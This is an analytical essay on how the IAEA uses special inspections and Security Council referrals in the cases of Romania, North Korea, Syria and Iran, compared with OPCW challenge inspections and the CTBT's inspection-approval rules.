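Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while under a safeguards agreement. The secretariat submitted a paper on special inspections to the Board that December, and the regional groups of states negotiated over it for the next two months.

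The IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) reports that in February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to make special inspections and to access additional information and locations. The Board tied this right to ensuring that all nuclear material in peaceful activities, including material a state has not declared, is under safeguards. At the IAEA's General Conference later that year, a speaker took this to mean that the Agency could act wherever there were signs of undeclared activity.

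The Board had not created a new right or amended any agreement, so a state's consent mattered as much as before. The Board also said it expected special inspections only on rare occasions, and critics later blamed that phrase for the tool's disuse.

To use this right, the Agency must also know where to look. Prime Minister John Major told Parliament in December 1991 that the Agency could use it against hidden activities only if it had access to information pointing to them (Hansard, 1991). In practice that meant intelligence from member states.

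### Romania asks for its own inspection

The first special inspection came within months, at Romania's request. On 29 April 1992 its government sent the Agency a special report. It had discovered that scientists under the former communist regime had done undeclared laboratory research on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used nuclear fuel. Inspectors confirmed that experiments in December 1985 had produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium. Hans Blix, the Director General, informed the Board of the case on 17 June. According to his letter in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992), the Board was satisfied and thanked Romania for coming forward. It passed the matter to the Security Council for information only.

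Romania had good reason to cooperate, since its new leaders had replaced the regime responsible for the breach. The inspection used the easier ground in paragraph 73, the special report, and Romania had consented before the Agency asked for anything. The case therefore did not test what happens when a government refuses.

### North Korea, 1992 to February 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it declared its nuclear material. It said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged reactor fuel at a large unfinished plant in Yongbyon that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

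Inspectors took samples there. Reprocessing leaves plutonium on one side and radioactive waste on the other, and the mix of isotopes in each depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor and when someone processed it. Plutonium and waste from the same batch should therefore match. From July 1992 the results did not:

- The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared.
- The declared plutonium pointed to waste that inspectors had not seen.
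- The analyses suggested several rounds of reprocessing, where North Korea had declared one.

In his Security Council briefing, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

North Korea had let inspectors take these samples freely. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history published by the US government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA staff member recalls that the Agency's techniques had improved so fast after Iraq that the North Koreans did not know what a swab could reveal.

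A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but the waste is harder to hide. Blix put it at about 200 cubic metres for every kilogram of plutonium, so the Agency looked for places that could store it. Satellite pictures from a third party suggested two at Yongbyon. One was a building near the laboratory, where Agency officials had seen a single storey with military equipment inside when they visited in September 1992. Pictures from its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. The other site lay across the road from a known waste store. Pictures taken that autumn showed people covering it with earth, removing the road and planting trees. Its layout closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the inspectors already knew.

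Blix tried to gain access without the formal procedure. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, he asked North Korea's atomic energy minister to let officials visit both sites and take samples under an earlier invitation. He thought this would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection, which the Agency had never made at an undeclared site. Further cables brought no agreement. On 9 January 1993 he mentioned Articles 73 and 77 of North Korea's agreement, which correspond to the paragraphs of the model agreement. A senior mission went to Pyongyang later that month, and an inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in the country without resolving the discrepancies or seeing the sites.

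North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the Agency was using information from a third party. The first objection is weak, since any government could put a military guard on a waste store. The second deserves more attention, because a government that supplies pictures can choose which ones, and its enemies have reason to wonder about the rest. The Agency answered in the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) that its own analysis of samples had raised the doubts. This is convincing, because the pictures only suggested where the missing waste might be.

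On 9 February Blix formally requested access to the two sites and to further records because the available information was inadequate. The reply of 15 February offered more talks but did not accept the request. The minister came to Vienna for talks the weekend before the Board's regular meeting, but these again produced no access.

Blix reported to the Board on 22 February. The members met in closed session because the evidence included confidential safeguards information. Staff presented the discrepancies and then satellite pictures showing the waste site as first built and the planted field that later replaced it. According to the veteran in the oral history, the Board had never before seen such a presentation about a particular state. On 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. It decided that access was "essential and urgent", in the words of paragraph 18, called on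 North Korea to grant it without delay, and told Blix to report back within one month.

The formal part had taken 16 days, and the informal part about seven months from the first discrepancies. Blix's patience probably helped him at the Board, where no member could claim he had rushed to accuse North Korea. It also gave North Korea plenty of warning about which buildings interested the inspectors.

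### Syria, where no request came

In 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, and in early 2008 the United States said it had been a secret reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, on 23 June 2008. They found uranium particles and asked to come back. The National's *Syria rejects atomic watchdog's inspection request* reports that the government refused, arguing that the NPT did not require repeat access and that the uranium must have come from the Israeli bombs. Paragraph 73 undercuts the first argument because it lets the Agency ask again whenever its information is inadequate, however many visits it has already made.

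Yukiya Amano, who became Director General in December 2009, kept making ordinary requests to Syria. In November 2010 he wrote directly to the Syrian foreign minister for the first time, according to Ynetnews' *Sources say Syria stonewalls IAEA*. He also warned in a report that information about the site was deteriorating or "lost entirely", according to Al Arabiya's *Syria's nuclear stonewalling deepens*. The United States urged him to request a special inspection, but he only called it "one of the options" and never requested one.

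In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (November 2010), Olli Heinonen, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards department until that year, called for inspectors to go to Dair Alzour and other places that might be connected to it. He argued that the Agency should use special inspections whenever it reaches an impasse, before the problem grows more complicated, and that its reluctance undermined its authority. He had inside knowledge, but his department had also gone two years without a request for a special inspection, although the decision was not his to make.

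Amano compared American intelligence with publicly available material instead of demanding a special inspection. In May 2011 he reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the Board found Syria in breach the next month. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he explained that Syria had been given "ample time" and that the Agency had enough information to draw a conclusion.

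Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, describes the consequences of this. Inspectors had not been to the site for three years, and many developing countries on the Board did not trust the secretariat's judgement. They objected that "very likely" was too weak to support a finding. According to Hibbs, the Agency's experts were virtually certain, but its lawyers had added the qualification.

If Amano had formally requested a special inspection and Syria had refused despite the Board's backing, members could have judged the refusal without having to agree on what had stood in the bombed building. But he may have doubted that the Board would back him, and Syria might not have given way.

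Later evidence supports both his conclusion and Heinonen's impatience. In August 2026, Syria's new government, which took over after Bashar al-Assad fled in late 2024, gave the Agency access to a site in Deir ez-Zor province for the first time since 2008 (Fayez and Dincel, 2026, *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time*). Inspectors found 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal at a newly declared site (Arab News, 2026, *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour*). The Agency attributed both the uranium and the building of a reactor to Assad's government, while Syrian officials denied any military purpose. A special inspection in 2010 might not have found the uranium, since the Agency has to name the place it wants to see. But the material then remained outside safeguards through more than a decade of civil war.

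### Why the tool lies almost unused

Heinonen counted only two attempts at special inspections by 2010, in Romania and North Korea, and there seem to have been none since. One harmless reason is that most states answer the Agency's questions. Heinonen notes that when undeclared work in South Korea and Libya came to light, both states gave inspectors everything they asked for, so the Agency did not need to make a formal request.

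Stigma also discourages special inspections. The oral history describes them as a standard clause that nobody used, because a request implied that the state was under suspicion. Each year without one made the next request look more like an accusation. The Board's expectation that they would be rare made this worse. Heinonen complains that some people came to see them as good in theory but never needed in practice. He thinks the Board was only predicting that few cases would arise, and the wording supports him, but a Director General who wants to avoid a quarrel can easily read it as a warning against requesting one.

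A Director General may also hold back for fear of being refused. If a state refuses and the Board and then the Security Council do not respond, every other government sees that it can refuse too. The only unwilling state to face such a demand, North Korea, announced 15 days after the Board's resolution that it would leave the NPT. The Board adopted that resolution in 1993 without a vote, but by 2011 it was split, and a Director General could not count on its support.

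For these reasons, each decision not to request a special inspection is understandable, but the power gets harder to use the longer it goes unused. Heinonen's proposal to use it routinely at every impasse would reduce the stigma only if the Agency also applied it to the friends of powerful states.

### Complementary access

After Iraq and North Korea, and a more encouraging experience in South Africa, the Board decided that the IAEA needed better ways to detect hidden activities. In 1997 it approved a different remedy, a model Additional Protocol that a state can accept on top of its safeguards agreement. A state that does so declares much more, including its uranium mines and fuel-cycle research, and gives inspectors a right of "complementary access" to check.

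| | Special inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| States bound | All with a safeguards agreement on the INFCIRC/153 model | Only those that also apply an Additional Protocol |
| Reason | A special report or inadequate information | On a nuclear site, a selective check is enough. Elsewhere, usually a question or inconsistency |
| Notice | None fixed, but consultation comes first | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site |
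| Places the state has not declared | With its agreement, or on the Board's demand | Environmental sampling. A state unable to give access must try to offer a nearby place or other means |

Complementary access avoids most of the stigma of a special inspection, because the Agency also uses it in states that nobody suspects. Any argument about consent takes place when a state signs the Additional Protocol, before a particular building is in dispute. Complementary access is the better tool for ordinary verification, and it has made special inspections unnecessary in many places where the Agency might once have had to consider them.

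The Additional Protocol is no substitute for special inspections in the hard cases. Neither North Korea in 1993 nor Syria in 2010 had one in force, and a state can stop applying a protocol that it never fully adopted. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily until 2006, then provisionally from 2016. Rauf (2025) recounts in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that inspectors took samples at three Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020 and found signs of undeclared nuclear material. Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021 (IAEA, 2025).

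For Iran, the Agency must therefore rely on the safeguards agreement and its special inspections. It has had no access to the country's key nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Rauf, a former IAEA official, points out that Iran must still send special reports on any material it may have lost, and that such a report would give the Agency the same ground for a special inspection that Romania did. But Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, has asked for "incremental steps" instead, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A practical reason is that a special inspection adds places to the routine list, and Iran is refusing visits to places already on it.

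A formal request would be more useful if the Agency learned where Iran had moved its uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Rauf calculates that this uranium would fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long.

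## How the IAEA Board refers a case to the Security Council

If a state keeps inspectors out, as North Korea did in 1993, the IAEA cannot force its way in. Its strongest step is to report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Under the Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, the Board of Governors, not the Director General, decides whether to report a state.

### What Article XII.C requires

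Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board of Governors".
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
5. The Board reports it to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

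According to the article *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can take the last three steps one after another or all at once. If the state does not correct its non-compliance within a reasonable time, the Board may also cut off Agency assistance and suspend its membership rights.

The Statute uses "shall" at each of these steps, so formally the Director General must pass a report on. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* likewise argues that the Board is required, not merely permitted, to report. But the Statute does not define non-compliance and sets no deadline for the Board.

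Article XII.C refers to the "recipient State" because it was written in 1956 with states that received Agency help with a project in mind. Safeguards on a country's whole nuclear programme came later, with the NPT, and the model safeguards agreement has a separate rule for reporting a state. Under paragraph 19, the Board may do so if it finds that inspectors cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

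| Provision | Ground | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Article XII.C of the Statute | The state has not complied with its safeguards obligations | The Board must report it |
| Paragraph 19 of the model agreement | The Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons | The Board may report it |
| Article III.B.4 of the Statute | The Agency's work raises a question within the Security Council's competence | The Agency must notify the Council |

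A state that hides a laboratory experiment has broken its safeguards agreement, even if inspectors later account for all the nuclear material. If a foreign air force destroys a state's uranium store, inspectors cannot verify what was in it, but the state may not have broken its agreement. The difference between breaking an agreement and having material that cannot be verified became important in Iran after June 2025.

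### What the Director General decides in practice

Inspectors usually bring the Director General measurements that do not fit a state's declarations, and rarely a document accusing the state of non-compliance. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes several steps in which the Agency asks the state for clarification before taking its concerns to the Board. These exchanges can last years. The Director General decides when they have gone on long enough, how to describe the result, and whether to send the Board a special report or wait for the next regular one.

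The choice of words matters because the Statute does not define "non-compliance". VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of it in the Agency's history. These include Romania, over about 100 milligrams of plutonium, but not South Korea, which admitted in 2004 that it had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium and separated some plutonium. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as Director General, called the South Korean case a matter of "serious concern", but the Board closed its discussion without finding non-compliance. Both governments had cooperated and both quantities were tiny, so it is hard to see a legal reason for the different outcomes.

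### North Korea and the first Iranian case

The Board has dealt with four major disputes in different ways.

| State | Finding of non-compliance | Report to the Security Council | Result in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | In the same resolution, 28 votes to 2, 4 abstentions | Resolution 825, without sanctions |
| Iran | 24 September 2005, 22 to 1, 12 abstentions | 4 February 2006, 27 to 3, 5 abstentions | Sanctions from December 2006 |
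| Syria | 9 June 2011 | In the same resolution, 17 to 6, 11 abstentions | None |
| Iran | 12 June 2025, 19 to 3, 11 abstentions | 9 September 2026, 23 to 3, 8 abstentions | A briefing in October 2026 |

In North Korea's case, the Board acted 51 days after Blix formally asked for access to the two suspected waste sites. It found that North Korea had not complied and that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. China and Libya voted against.

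On 11 May the Security Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the NPT and let the inspectors do their work, but imposed no penalty. China could have vetoed anything stronger. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

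The inspectors still did not get into the two sites. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's reactor and put off the question of its past plutonium production. After that deal collapsed, North Korea left the NPT in January 2003. The Board reported it to the Council again that February, by 31 votes to none, but the Council took no action until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

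The first Iranian case moved more slowly. In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had concealed its enrichment work for 18 years and had repeatedly breached its safeguards obligations. The Board deplored this but did not find Iran in non-compliance. Three weeks before the report, Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, sign the Additional Protocol and cooperate with the Agency, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Addressing Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2003) recounts. A referral might have ended that arrangement.

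In August 2005 Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. The next month the Board found that the breaches ElBaradei had described almost two years earlier amounted to non-compliance, but it postponed reporting Iran to the Council. Russia and China abstained. In January 2006 Iran resumed enrichment work, and in February Russia and China voted to report it to the Council.

That agreement among the permanent members made the referral effective. The Council first ordered Iran to halt its enrichment work and, when Iran refused, adopted a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran kept enriching uranium and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013, but the sanctions probably helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its programme.

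### Syria, 2011

The Board voted to refer Syria to the Security Council 16 days after Amano reported that the building at Dair Alzour was "very likely" a reactor. Only 17 of the 35 members supported the resolution, but it passed because the Board decides such questions by a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count.

Russia and China voted against referring Syria to the Security Council, where either could veto any measure. The Council discussed Syria behind closed doors in July and issued nothing. Syria did not let inspectors return to the site while Assad was in power.

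### Iran, June 2025 to November 2026

In November 2024 the Board asked Rafael Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of the uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (AFP, 2025) reports, citing diplomats, that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against the finding.

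Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in soon afterwards. Grossi did not need a finding of non-compliance to notify the Board and the Security Council that the attack had begun, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that he did so on 13 June.

In June 2025, as in 2005, the Board passed a resolution that postponed its report to the Security Council, and it then let 15 months pass. In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that reporting was a "mandatory obligation" and listed the meetings at which it had put this off (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). They attributed the delay to patience with Iran. They had also sponsored the June 2025 resolution, so they had not treated the duty as urgent themselves.

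The Board adopted two other resolutions in the meantime. In November 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium and the bombed sites, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution that combined the main legal grounds. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recalled the finding of non-compliance under Article XII.C and repeated, in the words of paragraph 19, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It also called action by Iran "essential and urgent", the phrase the Board had used against North Korea in 1993, but the Board did not yet report the case to the Council.

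On 9 September 2026 the Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution, the two earlier ones on non-compliance and his latest report to the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution. Diplomats told the Associated Press that one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

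The Board's elected membership changes after the General Conference each September, so the same 35 states voted in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. Over those ten months, support rose from 19 to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to 8. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites seems to have persuaded a few undecided governments to vote in favor.

The referral has changed little at the Security Council. The Council was already receiving Grossi's reports because the Board had requested this in November 2025, after the Council's old sanctions on Iran came back into force. Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend UN monitoring of those sanctions, although 11 members voted for it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

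The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so they could not prevent a meeting. On 27 October the Council adopted its agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, as Hosseini reported for an Iranian news site. Russia's ambassador argued that the Council had no procedural basis to discuss Iran's programme, because Moscow considers the file closed since October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired (reported in Sada El-Balad's *روسيا ترفض مناقشة الملف النووي الإيراني بمجلس الأمن وتدعو لحل سياسي للأزمة*). Grossi told the members that Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for.

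The dispute then returned to Vienna, where on 19 November the four sponsors again pressed Iran at the Board to let inspectors into the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026).

### How the report shapes the vote

Most Board members have no inspectors or satellites of their own to monitor the country concerned, so they rely on the Director General's account, and its wording often goes straight into their decisions. On 4 June 2026 Director General Grossi wrote that the lack of access in Iran was a matter of proliferation concern and of compliance with the safeguards agreement. Six days later the Board included that judgement in its resolution. In September the sponsors quoted a similar sentence from his next report as a reason to refer Iran.

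A cautious phrase can still lead the Board to find non-compliance, as "very likely" did in Syria's case. In the first Iranian case, ElBaradei wrote of "breaches" and "failures" and left the term "non-compliance" to the Board, which avoided it for almost two years.

The timing of reports also gives the Director General influence. Regular reports go out shortly before the Board's quarterly meetings, and a blunt one forces members to take a position within days. In a November 2026 report, which the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News covered, Grossi described the lack of information as a "serious proliferation concern" but also proposed gradual steps that might let inspectors return. Both governments that wanted pressure and those that wanted talks could cite it.

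This power has limits. The Board commissioned the assessment of May 2025, so Grossi did not choose its subject and only partly controlled its date. Large states compare his account with their own intelligence. The accused state can also answer in writing, as Iran did in June 2024 with a note on two of his reports, published in IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). A damning report does not guarantee a vote. The Board had the same description of Iran's breaches in 2003 as in 2005, and only the diplomacy had changed.

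### Complaints about ElBaradei and Grossi

The United States accused ElBaradei of being too soft. On 7 March 2003 he told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. After the invasion, American search teams found no such programme, confirming ElBaradei's assessment.

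In his November 2003 report, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei wrote that there was "no evidence" so far that Iran's undeclared material and activities were related to a weapons programme. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, called this "impossible to believe". ElBaradei replied that he could report only what the Agency could show. His report had also said that, given Iran's record of concealment, it would take time to conclude that the programme was peaceful. In December 2015 the Agency judged that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Bolton was therefore largely right about Iran, but that does not prove that ElBaradei misreported what his inspectors knew. Still, "no evidence" was a poor choice of words, because readers can easily take it to mean that there is nothing to find.

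In 2007 ElBaradei agreed on a work plan with Iran for answering the remaining questions. Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, objected that diplomacy was not the Agency's business. He replied that Iran was at last ready to discuss all the issues behind the crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) found that the Agency had essentially resolved most of the questions, but those about possible military work, which mattered most to Washington, stayed open for several more years.

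Iran accuses Grossi of the opposite bias. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that Iran's mission in Vienna demanded an end to "politically influenced reporting" in September 2026. Russia and China have also called his reports political. The most serious charge concerns the attacks of June 2025. According to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to Board members that the attacks came less than 24 hours after their vote, and asked whether the Agency was once again giving political cover to aggression.

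In a television interview that June, Grossi answered that military action is a political decision and that his report could hardly be a basis for it. He also said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Iran's spokesman replied that Grossi had said this too late and that his report had obscured it. The criticism has some merit, because a plain statement in the report would have reached the Board before it voted.

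The evidence that the vote caused the attack is weak. President Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and by his count the attack came on day 61. An air campaign of that size also takes months to prepare. The finding may have made the strikes easier to justify, but a Director General can avoid that effect only by withholding what the inspectors know.

Iran also objects that the Agency is punishing it for a situation that Iran's attackers created. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection* quotes the Iranian mission as saying that Grossi himself had acknowledged the attacks created unprecedented circumstances.

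This is a fair defence against part of the complaint, since no inspector can safely enter a collapsed tunnel during a war. It doesn't apply to the June 2025 finding, which concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites and came before the attacks. It also doesn't explain why Iran withheld information about its stockpile or, as Grossi told the Council, refused access to some undamaged facilities. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that he told the same meeting that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed plants. He would have had little reason to volunteer that if he were working for Iran's enemies.

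Both Directors General drew complaints from governments whose plans their reports obstructed, which is good evidence of their independence. The four sponsors' regular praise for Grossi's independence proves less because his reports support their case.

### The Board as a check

The Board's approval is meant to stop a Director General from taking a dispute to the Security Council on thin evidence. No Director General in the four cases pressed for a referral that the Board thought premature, so the cases do not show the Board stopping one. Directors General may have avoided premature requests because they knew that 35 governments would examine their reports. Blix's long effort to get access informally in 1992 fits that explanation, but the cases cannot show how much of the caution came from the Board and how much from the officials' own temperament.

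The drawbacks are easier to document. In the first Iranian case, the Board took 27 months after ElBaradei's November 2003 report to make a referral, though some of that time helped secure a suspension of enrichment. In Syria's case, doubt about the Board's support probably helped deter Amano from requesting a special inspection. Later discoveries confirmed the suspicions about Syria.

The Board cannot make the Council act. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, told AFP that the 2026 referral was "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block Western pressure. The sponsors' best answer is that the Board had a duty to report regardless of what the Council did next, and that ignoring that duty would teach other states that safeguards are optional. That is a reasonable defence of the referral as a way to keep the rules credible, but it offers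 little hope of getting inspectors back into the bombed sites.

The Board has much less control over the Director General's warnings than over referrals. Grossi's warnings about Iran reached governments and newspapers in every quarter of the 15 months during which the Board postponed its report. The Board's majority decides whether the Agency formally accuses a state, and the Security Council's permanent members decide whether that state faces penalties, but the Director General doesn't need approval from either for what he writes.

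## Choosing between prior approval and a later veto

The IAEA Board has to vote before a state's case goes to the Security Council, whereas the WHO Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern without a vote by governments. Treaty drafters also have options between these. Under prior approval, action cannot begin until a governing body agrees, while under a later veto it starts at once and continues unless the body stops it in time. An agency head may also be limited to raising the alarm, leaving any action to governments.

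Prior approval makes an unfounded action unlikely, but it gives a suspect time to hide evidence and lets its allies protect it by abstaining. Action subject to a later veto is faster and harder to block, which also makes a malicious request more likely to go through. A mistaken alarm does less harm than a mistaken inspection, but an alarm doesn't give inspectors access to a site.

### Later veto: challenge inspections

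The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in its 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it under an Executive Council of 41 governments. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, declared or not. Article IX of the treaty and an annex set out the procedure. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces them as *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

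1. The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Director-General acknowledges it within an hour, checks that it is complete, helps the state correct it if necessary and starts preparing.
3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It needs three-quarters of all its members, and it must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
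4. The Director-General tells the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives.
5. The inspected state must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
6. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it.

The OPCW Director-General chooses the inspectors and writes their mandate, but cannot start a challenge inspection or turn down a complete request because the suspicion looks weak. The requesting state decides whether its suspicion justifies an inspection. At the IAEA, by contrast, Blix could decide that North Korea's information was inadequate.

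Blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to vote against it. The requesting and inspected states cannot vote but still count toward the 41, so if both sit on the Council, only nine others need to decline. The Council may also have to vote before it knows exactly where the inspectors are going, because the requesting state can withhold the location until shortly before the 12-hour notice. This preserves surprise but makes an abusive request harder to recognize.

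Most of the 108 hours go to arguing about the boundary of the site. The inspected state has 24 hours to propose a different boundary and must bring the inspectors to the site within 36. If the state and the inspectors still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's boundary applies. It must include the whole area originally requested, so a state cannot shrink the site, but it can enlarge it and make the inspectors search more buildings.

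Inspectors can watch the exits from the moment they reach the site and check departing trucks, but they may not search people or private cars on their way out. Inside, the state may cover equipment, remove papers and shut down computers to protect secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is not hiding a violation.

### Why no state has requested one

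The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no state had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. No state seems to have requested one after the update either, although accusations of chemical weapons use continue. In March 2026 the UK government accused Russia before the Council of habitually using prohibited chemicals and raised reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan.

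Governments have found gentler methods, such as missions to countries that want help, which do not accuse those countries of anything. Over the past decade the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Germany, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, at governments' request or under decisions of its governing bodies.

The best-documented missed opportunity to request an inspection came in Syria in April 2018. After a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, points out that at least 12 Council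 members had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the strikes, one more than needed to stop the Council from blocking a request.

Greengarden is right that the Council would probably not have blocked an inspection, but it is less clear that one would have found anything. OPCW teams had already inspected Barzah twice in 2017 and reported nothing suspicious. Greengarden replies that Syria had had time to clean up, since it postponed the first visit and admitted the team more than five weeks after receiving notice. This is a good argument for short notice, but months had passed since then, and a government that had moved its stocks once could do it again. He also accepts that Syria might have refused an inspection. Refusal would have been a clear breach.

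Lawyers also disagree about whether a state must try consultation before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have held that it must exhaust all other procedures first, while the European Union has held that it need not. The EU has the better reading, because the treaty says that states "should, whenever possible" first try to clarify the matter, "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. Greengarden reports that the negotiators chose "should" in place of an earlier "shall". But an accused government can still use the dispute to try to delay an inspection.

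The short deadlines also depend on paperwork that many governments have not done. According to the OPCW, by the end of May 2025, 51 states had not designated an entry point for inspectors and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. About a quarter had not arranged the two-year visas that the treaty requires.

Challenge inspections and the IAEA's special inspections have both lain idle, although their voting rules differ. A state's refusal of a special inspection leads to a Board vote, whereas a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the Council stops it. The need for a vote therefore cannot be the main reason governments avoid such tools. They also have to accuse another state openly and risk finding nothing. Some of the disuse may be because the possibility of an inspection deters violations, but nobody can measure that.

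### Prior approval: the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) describes on-site inspections as one of four elements of the treaty's verification system, alongside a worldwide network of monitoring stations. According to the treaty text published by CTBTO, the organization preparing for the treaty's entry into force, 44 listed states must all ratify it before it takes effect. At the end of 2023, nine of these ratifications were missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which had withdrawn its own that November. Because the treaty is not in force, nobody can request an inspection yet, and the procedure is untested.

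Negotiators spent a long time on whether the Executive Council should have to approve inspections in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty, calls this the "red-light, green-light" dispute. Supporters of the red light wanted every inspection to go ahead unless the Council voted against it by a deadline, much as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Supporters of the green light wanted a vote in favour first, some by a two-thirds majority. The compromise was a green light requiring at least 30 yes votes from the Council's 51 members, four fewer than two-thirds.

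The deadlines start when a state submits its request. Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), the Director-General must pass the request to the suspected state within six hours and ask for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the team must reach the country within six days of that receipt. Preparations begin before the vote, so waiting for approval delays the team less than it seems to.

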